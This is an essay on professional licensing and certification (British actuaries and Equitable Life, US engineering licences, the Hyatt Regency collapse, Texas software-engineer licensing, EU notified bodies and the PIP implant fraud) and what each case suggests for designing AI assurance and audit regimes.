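Actuaries work out how much money an insurer or pension fund must hold today to pay pensions and life insurance claims decades from now. Laws in Britain and the United States reserve a few tasks, such as certifying a pension fund's finances, for recognised actuaries. Others may compete for the rest of the work, since neither country licenses actuaries the way American states license accountants. According to HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005), about three quarters of British actuaries held no reserved role, and the whole profession had only about 4,500 fully qualified members in practice. AI assurance will probably be at least as small for some years, so it matters how such a small group got and kept its legal position.

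### Judgement against fixed rules

Actuaries in London founded the Institute of Actuaries in 1848, and their Scottish colleagues formed a separate Faculty in 1856. Life insurance had a poor reputation at the time because some companies collected premiums for years and then failed before they had to pay out. In 1853 a parliamentary committee asked actuaries how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one.

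The historian Theodore Porter describes the actuaries' answers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), actuaries from reputable companies replied that no fixed procedure would work because soundness depended on judgement, and that uniform state rules might only produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell had told an earlier committee that he feared the government would choose a brilliant mathematician fresh from university, with no experience of setting a premium, as its official actuary. When the 1853 committee asked Samuel Ingall how to make companies' reports accurate, he said the best security was the character of the people who produced them.

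These answers suited the actuaries, since a published formula would have let a clerk check their work. The actuaries also disagreed with one another. Tidd Pratt, the official who certified the rates of friendly societies (small mutual insurers, mostly for working people), told a House of Lords committee that the tables of four leading actuaries differed materially. He wanted the government to pay for a common set.

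Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argued that outsiders impose rules on experts they distrust, while experts with enough standing keep their discretion. American accountants claimed in the 1920s and 1930s that company figures meant little without an expert's interpretation, and they lost to regulators who wanted standard categories, although British actuaries had won with a similar argument. If Porter is right, a field's use of fixed rules depends more on how far people trust its practitioners than on which method works better. AI assurers start with little public trust, so legislators will probably press them to use fixed tests and scores even where an experienced tester's judgement would be more reliable.

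Parliament left the calculations to the actuaries but made companies publish the results. The Life Assurance Companies Act of 1870, which followed the collapse of the Albert Life Assurance Company, required each company to have an actuary investigate its finances at set intervals and to send a summary, in a prescribed form, to the Board of Trade, a government department. The Spectator reported that most of the 125 British companies had done so by August 1874, and thought that an ordinary man could now choose an insurer intelligently for the first time.

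Insurance legislation in the 1970s went further and required every life insurer to have an appointed actuary, a named person qualified through the Institute or the Faculty who calculated and certified what the company owed its policyholders. The appointed actuary worked for the insurer but also had to warn the regulators if something was going wrong. The calculations fell outside the audit, and the rules did not require a second actuary to review them.

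### What Equitable Life promised

Equitable Life was the world's oldest mutual life insurer, owned by its policyholders. From the 1950s until 1988 it sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, which set the minimum yearly income for life that a retired person could buy with each pound of a lump sum. At a rate of 10 per cent, £100,000 buys £10,000 a year. For decades the ordinary rate was higher than the guaranteed one, so the guarantees cost Equitable nothing. Then interest rates fell and people lived longer, and from 1995 the guaranteed rate was usually higher.

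Equitable responded by changing the final bonus, a discretionary sum that it added to a policy at retirement. Policyholders who chose the guaranteed rate received a smaller bonus. If F is the whole fund including the normal final bonus, G is the fund without it, c is the current annuity rate and g is the guaranteed rate, Equitable paid

yearly income = the larger of F × c and G × g.

The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees* includes a worked example that Chris Headdon, by then Equitable's appointed actuary, sent the directors in September 1998. A policyholder has £80,000 in guaranteed benefits and a £20,000 final bonus, and the guaranteed rate is 10 per cent. If the current rate is 9 per cent, the whole £100,000 buys £9,000 a year. If the policyholder insists on the guaranteed rate, Equitable cuts the bonus to £10,000, and 10 per cent of the remaining £90,000 is again £9,000. If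 the current rate is 7.5 per cent, the whole fund buys only £7,500 a year, so Equitable pays £8,000, which is 10 per cent of the £80,000 in guaranteed benefits.

Some policyholders believed the guaranteed rate applied to the whole fund, which would give them F × g, or £10,000 a year. On that reading, Equitable's method cost the person in the example £1,000 a year in the first case and £2,000 in the second.

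Headdon thought the method was fair. The £100,000 was already the full value of the person's contributions, and a mutual has no outside shareholders, so other policyholders would have to pay for anything extra. But Equitable's annual statements had shown people the full fund, with a note about the guarantees, and its past illustrations had applied the guaranteed rate to all of it. Headdon estimated that applying the guaranteed rate to the full fund would cost up to about £1.5 billion, and he expected to set aside about £100 million.

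### One man in two posts

Roy Ranson had been Equitable's appointed actuary since 1982. He became chief executive in 1991 and held both posts until 1997, so he had a duty to warn regulators about the management he led.

Andrew Soundy, a staff actuary, wrote to Ranson in November 1993 that people might think the bonus method underhand, and proposed alternatives. Headdon opposed him, and Soundy failed to persuade his two seniors. When the problem returned in 1998, Headdon made clear that actuarial staff should support the policy without question.

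Ann Abraham, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, later found that the regulators had neutralised the appointed actuary as a whistle-blower by allowing the dual role. She called their approach before July 1998 "passive, reactive, and complacent". According to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact*, she concluded that they should not have approved Ranson's appointment in 1991 without making him give up the actuary's post, and that for six years they failed to consider using their powers to seek his removal.

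Equitable brought a test case against a policyholder, Alan Hyman, asking the courts to approve its bonus policy. It relied on a clause in its constitution that gave the directors discretion over bonuses. On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against it. The law firm CMS's *House of Lords delivers Equitable Life judgement* explained that the judges found an implied limit on this discretion. The directors could not pay people a smaller bonus for choosing the guaranteed rate. Equitable had to find about £1.5 billion. It put itself up for sale, found no buyer and closed to new business on 8 December, according to the official notes to the *Equitable Life (Payments) Act 2010*.

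The government asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate. *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004) identified problems beyond the guarantees. In its summary to Parliament, the Treasury said that a culture of "manipulation" and "concealment" among some former senior managers had let bonuses weaken the society, and that the executives had not kept the board fully informed (Hansard, 2004).

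Headdon disagreed. In Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose*, he blamed the House of Lords for finding a guarantee "that no-one previously had thought was there". His view had some support, since the first judge to hear the case had sided with Equitable. But Soundy had raised the alarm almost seven years before the ruling, and an internal paper of April 1998 listed a court case among the risks of keeping the policy. Planning for unlikely but ruinous outcomes is also a large part of an actuary's job.

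Penrose also criticised the profession. Actuaries had written their guidance by consensus, so it tended towards what the least demanding of them would accept. A conduct rule had once stopped them from criticising fellow appointed actuaries. Disciplinary action began only when someone complained, although customers could rarely recognise bad advice and might not feel its effects for years. Equitable's new management called the profession's own inquiry into the company a whitewash because it avoided the question of blame, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Equitable attacks actuaries report*. The new managers had an interest in blaming their predecessors. But a watchdog also later declined to investigate Ranson, because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in the City again, according to Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action*.

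### An outside body for standards and oversight

After Penrose reported, the government asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the whole profession. He thought continued self-regulation was unlikely to restore public confidence. Full regulation by the state might fix technical standards in legislation, and a dedicated regulator would cost too much for a profession of 4,500 people. Morris chose a middle course in which the profession would keep regulating itself under an independent overseer. Almost everyone he consulted agreed, including the profession's leaders.

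He gave the job to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which already oversaw British accountants, much as the PCAOB oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. The FRC set up a Board for Actuarial Standards to write technical standards. Its Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations* (2006) dates the start of outside oversight to April 2006. The profession kept its examinations and ethical code, under FRC supervision.

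Morris found evidence for both sides of the Victorian argument. Loose guidance had left individual actuaries too much discretion, as Penrose said. But until 2001, insurance regulations had required life insurers to value their liabilities by a single formula, and Morris thought this might have held back newer techniques from financial economics. The actuaries of 1853 had feared roughly the same thing. Morris proposed leaving room for judgement and making actuaries disclose it. Their reports would have to give the assumptions and methods, identify where the actuary had exercised judgement, and show how the result would change under different assumptions. AI assurers could adopt this rule now, since it does not depend on agreement about methods.

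The financial regulator had already abolished the role of appointed actuary in December 2004. It split the work among several roles, including a reviewing actuary, independent of the insurer, who advises the auditor on the insurer's liabilities. Morris recommended keeping the reserved roles in life insurance and pensions because actuaries had a unique advantage in valuing long-term liabilities, but he saw no reason for a permanent monopoly if other people acquired the skill. General insurance, such as cover for cars and buildings, involves shorter-term liabilities, and statisticians and risk managers already worked on them. He suggested that general insurers take advice from a skilled person, who need not be an actuary.

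Morris was more cautious about conflicts of interest in pensions. The same actuary could advise both a scheme's trustees, who want it to be well funded, and the employer, who may want to pay in less. Some actuarial firms told him that separate advisers would add little to the cost, because both could use the same calculations. Morris still thought compulsory separation was disproportionate. He proposed that the trustees, the employer and the actuary sign an agreement that no material conflict existed. If any of them later declared a conflict, the trustees could keep the actuary and the employer would find another.

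Actuaries kept their place in the industry. *The roles of actuaries in UK life offices* (2015) found them in many important posts, though fewer were executive directors than in 1990. The Institute and the Faculty merged in 2010, and the combined body still regulates its members under a Royal Charter, according to IFoA's *Setting the standard*. In July 2024 the government announced a draft bill on audit reform that would affect that arrangement again.

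### Enrolled actuaries in the United States

American law separates the public list of actuaries who may sign from the private bodies that train them. Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) in 1974, after workers had lost much or all of their pensions in failures such as the closure of Studebaker's Indiana car factory. The Act required employers to fund their pension plans on a schedule and reserved the job of calculating the payments for enrolled actuaries. According to the IRS guide *Enrolled actuary*, they have met the requirements of the Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries and have its approval to do actuarial work under ERISA. The Treasury and Labor departments appoint the board.

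ERISA also specifies whom the actuary serves. The plan's administrator must hire the enrolled actuary on behalf of everyone in the plan, and the actuary's assumptions must represent a best estimate of what will happen. British pension law was less clear about whom the actuary served.

Candidates must have relevant experience and pass two federal examinations. EA-1 covers compound interest and the mathematics of survival and death, and EA-2 covers pension funding and pension law. The Society of Actuaries, a private association, runs both for the board. Under the September 2026 rules in the IRS's *Structure of the examinations*, candidates can skip EA-1 if they have passed certain of the society's own examinations or an approved university course. The waiver does not cover EA-2, which tests what the federal role requires. Passing both parts of EA-2 also counts towards the society's own qualifications,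 according to the society's *Enrolled Actuaries Examinations (EA-1, EA-2 Segment F, EA-2 Segment L)*.

Enrolled actuaries must follow the Joint Board's regulations and the Treasury's rules for representing clients before the IRS. Those who belong to the main private societies and issue professional opinions have further obligations. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which investigates complaints for these societies, has warned them that meeting the federal continuing education requirement is probably not enough to satisfy those obligations.

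State insurance law creates a similar role. Each year, insurers must file a qualified actuary's opinion on their reserves, the money they hold for future claims. State rules largely take their definition of "qualified" from the American Academy of Actuaries, a private association that sets standards for such opinions. The actuary may be the insurer's own employee, as Ranson was at Equitable. State insurance departments can challenge the opinion, but Equitable's regulators could also have asked harder questions and did not.

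### What AI assurance could borrow

A legislature could use the same design for AI. It would name one document, such as the yearly finding on whether a frontier developer followed its safety framework, and let only people on a public list sign it. A small public board would decide what signers must know, and private bodies would teach and examine them. Engineers could keep testing models without permission, which matters because the field has so few of them.

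Equitable's history suggests that the signer should hold no management post at the developer, that a second practitioner from outside should check the work, and that the profession should not write its own standards unsupervised.

The design also needs examining bodies that people already trust. The Institute of Actuaries had existed for more than a century before Parliament created the appointed actuary, and the Society of Actuaries was 25 years old when Congress passed ERISA. The consortium that the British government set up for AI assurance might grow into such a body, but its members would first have to agree on what to examine. A profession that trains its own members can also become isolated. Morris found British actuaries too insular and slow to take up ideas from economics and statistics. In *Newton, Leibniz and Actuarial Science*, Macdonald (2025) conjectures that this insularity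 began when Britain created a separate profession to supply its insurers with mathematics, while continental Europe found the expertise in universities, where the work that led to modern financial mathematics was done.

The largest difference is in the knowledge an actuary relies on when signing. Actuaries had data before they had an institute. In 1843 a committee of them published a mortality table from the pooled records of 17 insurers, and the Institute of Actuaries and the Faculty of Actuaries later supervised much larger ones, such as *British Offices Life Tables, 1893* (1903). Suppose the records show that one in every 100 men aged 40 dies within a year. A one-year policy that pays £1,000 on death then costs the insurer about £10 for each man, before interest and expenses, and another actuary with the same table will get the same answer.

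AI assurers have no such table. A laboratory may know that a model broke into a practice network in three attempts out of ten, but nobody has counted how often models with that score go on to help someone cause serious damage. Developers also replace their models within months, so by the time anyone had collected enough cases, most would involve models that few people still used.

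## Engineers: licences after disasters, and the failed licence for software

Every US state licenses engineers, who sign drawings much as accountants sign audit reports. Engineers often trace their licences to disasters, but the dates only partly support that story. This matters to anyone who expects an AI accident to create an AI assurance profession. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, but hardly anyone applied.

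### Permits, a dam and a school

Wyoming passed the first licensing law for engineers in 1907, and no disaster prompted it. People without engineering training were applying for mining permits, according to *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, a civil engineers' history from ASCE's Texas Section. Clarence Johnston, the state engineer, and several colleagues wrote a bill that created a board of examiners and required anyone claiming to be an engineer or land surveyor to register. *Professional Regulation*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers, an association of licence holders, adds that people who had benefited from the lack of standards opposed the bill. After it passed, Johnston noticed a difference in the drawings applicants submitted, according to the ASCE history. He was judging a law he had helped write, but few people were better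 placed to notice a change.

Other states were slow to copy Wyoming. Only three had done so by 1917, according to Engineering and Science, a Caltech magazine. In 1922 the American Association of Engineers adopted a platform calling for a registration law in every state. NSPE's *100 years engineering licensure* counts 28 states with laws by 1934, the year NSPE was founded, and 17 more between 1935 and 1940, partly through the efforts of NSPE members. Montana was the last state to pass a law, in 1947.

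California's law did follow a disaster. In March 1928 the St. Francis Dam, which the Los Angeles water department had built, gave way, and the flood killed more than 432 people. Rogers, in *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*, credits the failure with bringing about professional registration for engineers. William Mulholland, who designed the dam, was self-taught, as many Californian civil engineers were, and had mostly built earth embankments before. According to *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)*, a case study, nobody had the authority to review the design. Since 1917 state officials had been able to review many dams, but cities with their own engineering departments were exempt. (The case study calls the 1917 measure a licensing law, but other accounts date registration to 1929.)

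In 1929 the legislature created a board to register civil engineers and ended the cities' exemption from review, as Water Power Magazine recounts. Ending the exemption dealt more directly with what had gone wrong, because the dam had needed a second engineer with the power to reject the design. Mulholland had more than 40 years of experience and would probably have qualified for any register that admitted established practitioners, as New York's did for accountants in 1896. A later California act suited its accident better, because it followed an explosion at a site where a man posing as a chemical engineer was in charge of the chemicals.

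Texas looks like the clearest case of a disaster producing a licensing law. In March 1937 a faulty gas connection caused an explosion at a school in New London that killed nearly 300 students and teachers. According to SNAC's archival note *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, the public believed poor engineering was at least partly to blame. The legislature passed a licensing act as emergency legislation, and the governor signed it on 28 May, ten weeks after the explosion. The act banned anyone from practising engineering, or offering to, without a licence from a new state board.

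When Texas legislators passed their licensing law ten weeks after the explosion, more than half the states already had such laws to copy, and engineers had been campaigning for them for 15 years. The explosion probably explains why Texas acted in 1937, and the campaign why it chose licensing over, say, compulsory inspection of school gas pipes. Most of the 17 states that passed laws in those years had no disaster like New London, though the news from Texas may have helped. Both explanations come from organisations with a stake in them, since licensing boards benefit from an origin in public safety and NSPE benefits from credit for the laws.

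If AI assurance develops in the same way, a serious accident would lead legislators to adopt whatever proposal was already written, including its flaws.

### What a licence requires

State boards issue the licences, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), a non-profit whose members are the boards, writes the examinations they share. The usual candidate earns an accredited four-year degree and passes an examination in engineering fundamentals around graduation. After four years of acceptable experience, the candidate takes a second examination in one branch of engineering and provides references from licensed engineers. Those who pass become professional engineers (PEs).

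NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports that 29,838 people took the PE examination in the year to September 2025. About 60 per cent of first-time candidates passed in most branches of civil engineering, and 77 per cent in thermal and fluid systems. Pass rates were highest among candidates with four years of experience and fell as experience rose beyond that. This pattern suggests that the examination rewards recent study more than long practice, though it may also arise because weaker candidates sit the examination later.

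In most states, a licence is not limited to a particular specialism. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, explain that professional engineers must judge whether they are competent to take a job, and that the state can fine them or withdraw the licence if they judge badly. Hundreds of people may contribute to a bridge's design, but the law requires only that a licensed engineer take charge of it and stamp the drawings with a personal seal.

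### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals explained the collapse in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

One walkway hung directly above the other. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, and each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. If each walkway puts a load P on each of its connections, then

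load on a fourth-floor connection = P in the original design, and P + P = 2P after the change.

The fourth-floor connections failed about a year after the hotel was finished. Even the original version had not met the city's building code.

Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, had expected Havens to design the connections. Havens read Duncan's drawings to mean that Duncan had already designed them. The industry's steel manual gave ready-made designs for simple connections, which a fabricator could copy without an engineer. These connections needed their own calculations because they carried concentrated loads, and if one failed, no other could take over its load. Duncan had not made the necessary calculations when he told a technician that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept" and assured an architect that the change was safe.

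Duncan's firm had a chance to catch the error when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid it an extra fee to check the whole atrium. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, promised to look at every connection himself. But the firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that it had found the walkways satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board brought a complaint in February 1984. After a 27-day hearing, an administrative commission found Duncan and Gillum guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty." The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the decision in 1988.

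Gillum argued that he should not lose his licence over Duncan's mistakes. The court disagreed because Gillum's seal was on the drawings. Under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any part of a project is responsible for all of its engineering, unless they attach a sealed statement that names the documents the seal covers and disclaims responsibility for the rest. The engineers also argued that the profession customarily let fabricators design connections, but the court replied that custom could not override the statute. They pointed out that one of their faults, specifying rods of ordinary strength, had not caused the collapse, since the rods held. The court said they could be disciplined for neglecting their duty even if nothing had collapsed.

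AI assurance could copy these rules without waiting for better tests. A lead auditor who signed a finding would answer for the whole audit, including the work of subcontracted model testers, unless a signed statement named the parts the signature covered and disclaimed the rest. Discipline that does not depend on harm would be especially useful, because a careless AI audit will often have no visible consequence. But someone still has to find the carelessness, as inspectors in accounting do by reviewing firms' files whether or not there has been a scandal. The Missouri board acted two and a half years after the collapse, and it would probably never have heard about the missing calculations if the walkways had stayed up.

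### The industrial exemption

Missouri's licensing statute exempted full-time employees of a manufacturer who did engineering on the manufacturer's own products, which covered the steel fabricator's staff in the Hyatt case. Most states have a version of this rule, which engineers call the industrial exemption. According to Engineering Ethics Blog, it dates from the 1930s, when corporations responded to the engineering societies' lobbying for licensing laws.

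States count licences but not the engineers who can work without one, so it is hard to measure how many engineers the exemption covers. PDH-Pro's *How Many Engineers are Licensed in the United States* cites an NCEES figure of 494,542 licences held in the engineer's home state in 2022. Surveys of graduates give a better idea of what share are licensed. Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, a blog post that repeats older figures, puts the licensed share of American engineering graduates at 18 per cent in 1996. The share was 44 per cent for civil engineers, 9 per cent for electrical engineers and 8 per cent for chemical engineers. Knight and Leveson reported a similar gap between civil and electrical engineers in 2001.

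About four fifths of engineers had no licence. The industrial exemption explains only some of these cases, because the unlicensed also include federal employees and juniors who work under a licensed engineer. Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, in *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States*, found that 14 states had no industrial exemption, although Knight and Leveson thought nearly all states had one. It seems reasonable to guess that the exemption covered more than half of all engineers.

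NSPE wants the exemption abolished, arguing that exempt engineers also make decisions that affect public safety. Its *tale two paradigms* cites the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, where the law did not require licensed engineers. The example would be stronger with evidence that a licensed engineer would have acted differently. NSPE's members would also gain from a wider requirement. The usual defence of the exemption is that a large company can judge its own staff. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* makes a related argument, that corporations can tell "professionals and charlatans" apart when they hire software consultants. That ability protects the employer from bad engineers but does less for people who live near a refinery.

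In Texas the exemption explicitly covers computer software. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014), a company's own employees could research, design and produce its products without a licence. A consulting firm that did the same engineering had to register, use a licensed engineer and seal the final documents, even when its client was exempt. Contract workers were exempt if the company directly supervised them, even if a staffing agency paid their salaries.

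If a state licensed AI model testing on these terms, a developer's own researchers could build a model, test it for dangerous abilities and approve its release without any of them holding a licence. Evaluators hired as contract staff under the developer's managers would also be exempt, but an outside laboratory would need a licence to run the same tests.

This is less damaging for assurance than for design, because an audit law requires an outsider's signature anyway. But the outsider will often have to rely on the developer's internal test results. A licensing law could exempt developers' staff and still hold the auditor responsible for checking those results, as Missouri held Gillum responsible for connections he had expected a fabricator to design.

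### Texas licenses software engineers

In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineering as a distinct branch of engineering. The board presented this as a favour to programmers. In *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999), John Speed, its former executive director, explained that only licensed professional engineers could use an engineering title without restriction, though thousands of programmers had "software engineer" on their business cards. A programmer who wrote control software for a client's power system was practising engineering and needed a licence or an exemption, while one who wrote accounting software needed no licence but broke the law by calling the work software engineering.

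No suitable examination existed, so the board admitted people on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. According to Wittliff (2012), in *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers*, Don Bagert was the first licence holder and Texas admitted more than 60 others by experience.

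Some legislators thought the board had moved too early. Barrientos's *S.B. No. 1353*, a Texas Senate bill of 1999, would have stopped the board from regulating software engineering until a suitable examination existed and at least four universities had run accredited degrees for three years. It would also have exempted people already in the field from needing a licence. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999), a committee replaced this with a milder version that would have required an advisory committee to define software engineering first.

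The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, at first helped Texas to develop a licensing examination, but in May 1999 its council decided to oppose licensing and withdrew. *Not Now, Not Like This* gives its reasons. The Texas board had told an ACM panel that it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no test could do that, because programs had no building codes and nobody knew how to examine a program's structure as an engineer examines a building's. A licence would give the public false assurance. The Texas scheme also covered consultants but left out the employees who wrote most safety-critical software.

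Some council members also suspected a contest over jurisdiction. Two Canadian engineering bodies had sued a university in Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. Traditional engineering was attracting relatively fewer people than programming, and the council members worried that groups that depended on licence fees would see software engineers as a source of growth. Their suspicion fits Larson's account of professions, while on Abbott's account the ACM would also have been defending its own territory.

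Knight and Leveson, who chaired a later ACM task force, gave more practical objections:

- The fundamentals examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would crowd out the study of computing.
- Examinations typically took three years to update.
- Legal challenges from candidates had pushed NCEES into using only multiple-choice questions, a poor way to test whether someone can build safe software.
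- An IEEE committee was writing down what software engineers should know, but it had deliberately left out the special knowledge needed for safety-critical systems.

Supporters of licensing replied that many software failures came from ignorance of simple, accepted principles, and that examiners could test knowledge of these without a complete theory of the subject. Some ACM panellists also hoped that introducing licences would make the field mature. Speed thought the field was already far more mature than its practitioners realised.

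In 2002 the Rice professors concluded that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative." No student had asked them about it in four years, and they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction". They had opposed licensing from the start, but with only a few dozen licence holders in the field, it could hardly have had much effect either way.

### The national examination, 2013 to 2019

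NCEES agreed to develop a national software exam after ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. It first offered the exam in 2013. Wittliff, then NSPE's president, welcomed the exam in the society's magazine, listing the aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear reactors that depended on software.

The software engineering examination attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings. NCEES reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its directors decided to end the software examination after April 2019. Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's examinations, told NSPE (2018) that few software graduates were taking even the fundamentals examination, and that it was hard to attract candidates when the state boards did not regulate the field.

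Low candidate numbers alone do not end an examination. NCEES still offers nuclear engineering and computer engineering, which had only 15 and 26 candidates in the year to September 2025. Electrical power, in the same family of examinations as computer engineering, had 3,951. Many of those candidates presumably design electrical systems for buildings, where a licensed engineer has to seal the drawings. Software engineers had no equivalent documents that only a licensed engineer could approve.

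Britain had tried a similar scheme without the legal ban. According to a sidebar to Speed's article, software engineers there had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade, but few did because employers did not ask for the title. Employers had little reason to ask for it while so few candidates had it.

### Which objections apply to AI assurance

The ACM's objection that a licensing law would cover only outside consultants was a good one for software writers, since most of them were employees. It is much weaker for AI assurance, because auditors are outsiders by design and such a law would cover nearly all of them.

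The lack of an equivalent to building codes is still a serious problem, though mainly for testing models for dangerous abilities. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework can draw on a century of audit practice, but a tester has nothing like the steel manual that Havens could use for simple connections. Almost every test needs its own judgement, so examiners would struggle to write questions with one agreed answer. The three-year cycle for updating examinations would also be a bigger problem than it was for software in 2002, because models change within months. A licence could examine the stable parts of the work, such as evidence, independence, experimental design and the law, and leave particular testing methods to continuing education.

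The complaint about thermodynamics is an objection to making people in a new field pass an old profession's entry test. It would apply equally to a rule that AI auditors must first qualify as accountants.

Knight and Leveson also warned that a licence might expose software engineers to malpractice claims, which American courts had refused to hear because theirs was not a licensed profession. Juries and insurers could then have decided what counted as good practice. This exposure was a drawback for programmers, but some of it is desirable for auditors, since investors' right to sue gave accountants a reason to be careful. A small AI testing laboratory, however, might not be able to afford the insurance.

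The danger of false reassurance applies fully to AI auditors. People would take a state licence to mean that the state knows what a competent test of a frontier model looks like, which it currently does not know.

The failed examination also shows that a credential has little value if nobody has to use it. Illinois will require AI audits but won't require auditors to hold any credential, so a national examination for AI auditors introduced now could attract as few candidates as the software examination did.

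Knight and Leveson suggested several alternatives to licensing people. One was to have independent bodies inspect and certify software and the products that contain it, much as Europe already does with many dangerous products.

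## Europe's notified bodies: private firms that certify products

Before a company may sell a pacemaker or a passenger lift in the European Union, it has to pay a private firm to assess the product. EU law calls these firms notified bodies, because a national government vets each one and then notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the other member states. The company can choose a notified body in any member state, and one certificate lets it sell the product throughout the EU.

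Governments approve each notified body as a firm. Its auditors need suitable training and experience, but they hold no licence of their own, and none of them is personally responsible for a certificate the way Jack Gillum was for the drawings he sealed in Kansas City.

### From approval to withdrawal

To become a notified body, a firm applies to an authority in its own country, which checks the firm's staff, procedures and independence. Approval, which the law calls designation, covers only certain kinds of product. For example, under Article 30 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the authority must state which types of AI system the firm may assess (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 30 Notification Procedure*).

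The maker then signs a contract with a body whose designation covers its product. For riskier medical devices, the conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements) has two parts. Auditors examine the maker's quality management system, which is its procedures for designing, buying materials, manufacturing and handling complaints. Other specialists read the technical file, which contains the maker's evidence that the design is safe.

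After issuing a certificate, the notified body makes surveillance visits to check that the maker still follows its procedures, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. Under the AI Act, the body must report every refusal, suspension and withdrawal to the national authority, according to Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*. It must also tell other notified bodies about quality systems it has rejected, which makes it harder for a maker to get a certificate from another body after a refusal.

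Medical device certificates expire after five years. The Commission wants to drop the expiry date and have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews based on risk (Taylor, 2026, *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*).

### Poly Implant Prothèse and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Its auditors reviewed the quality-system procedures and records that PIP showed them. They never tested an implant or inspected the company's business records.

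PIP's technical file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from TÜV Rheinland. Inspectors from the French health products agency uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

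The auditors of McKesson & Robbins had similarly trusted paperwork. An AI developer could mislead an auditor much as PIP did, by providing one version of a model for the audit and another to customers. The auditor could guard against this by also testing the version on sale through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer when.

PIP became insolvent, so its victims sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the device rules had required.

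The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records. If it had evidence that a device might break the rules, however, it had to take every step needed to determine whether the certificate could remain valid. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

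The weakness of this rule is that a certifier who checks very little will seldom find evidence that obliges it to check more. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a negligent notified body could in principle be liable for patients' injuries.

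French courts were harder on TÜV Rheinland, though not consistently. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

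So two patients with the same implants and the same certifier could get different rulings in France and Germany. Legislators who want people harmed by an AI system to be able to sue a careless auditor would be wise to say so in the statute, as Congress did for investors in 1933.

### Stricter rules and a queue

In 2017 the EU replaced its medical device directives with a regulation that addressed several of the gaps in the PIP case. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in examining each applicant for designation, so a lenient country cannot approve weak firms on its own.

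Every existing notified body had to apply again under these rules. Around 80 had certified devices in the early 2010s. Team-NB (2026), the device certifiers' association, counts only 18 designated under the new regulation in 2020 and 36 in 2022, the year after it took effect. By 2025 there were 52. Part of the fall came before the reform, when some firms left the business as governments tightened their checks after the PIP scandal.

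The applications arrived faster than the remaining firms could handle them. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for, tracks the backlog:

| | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

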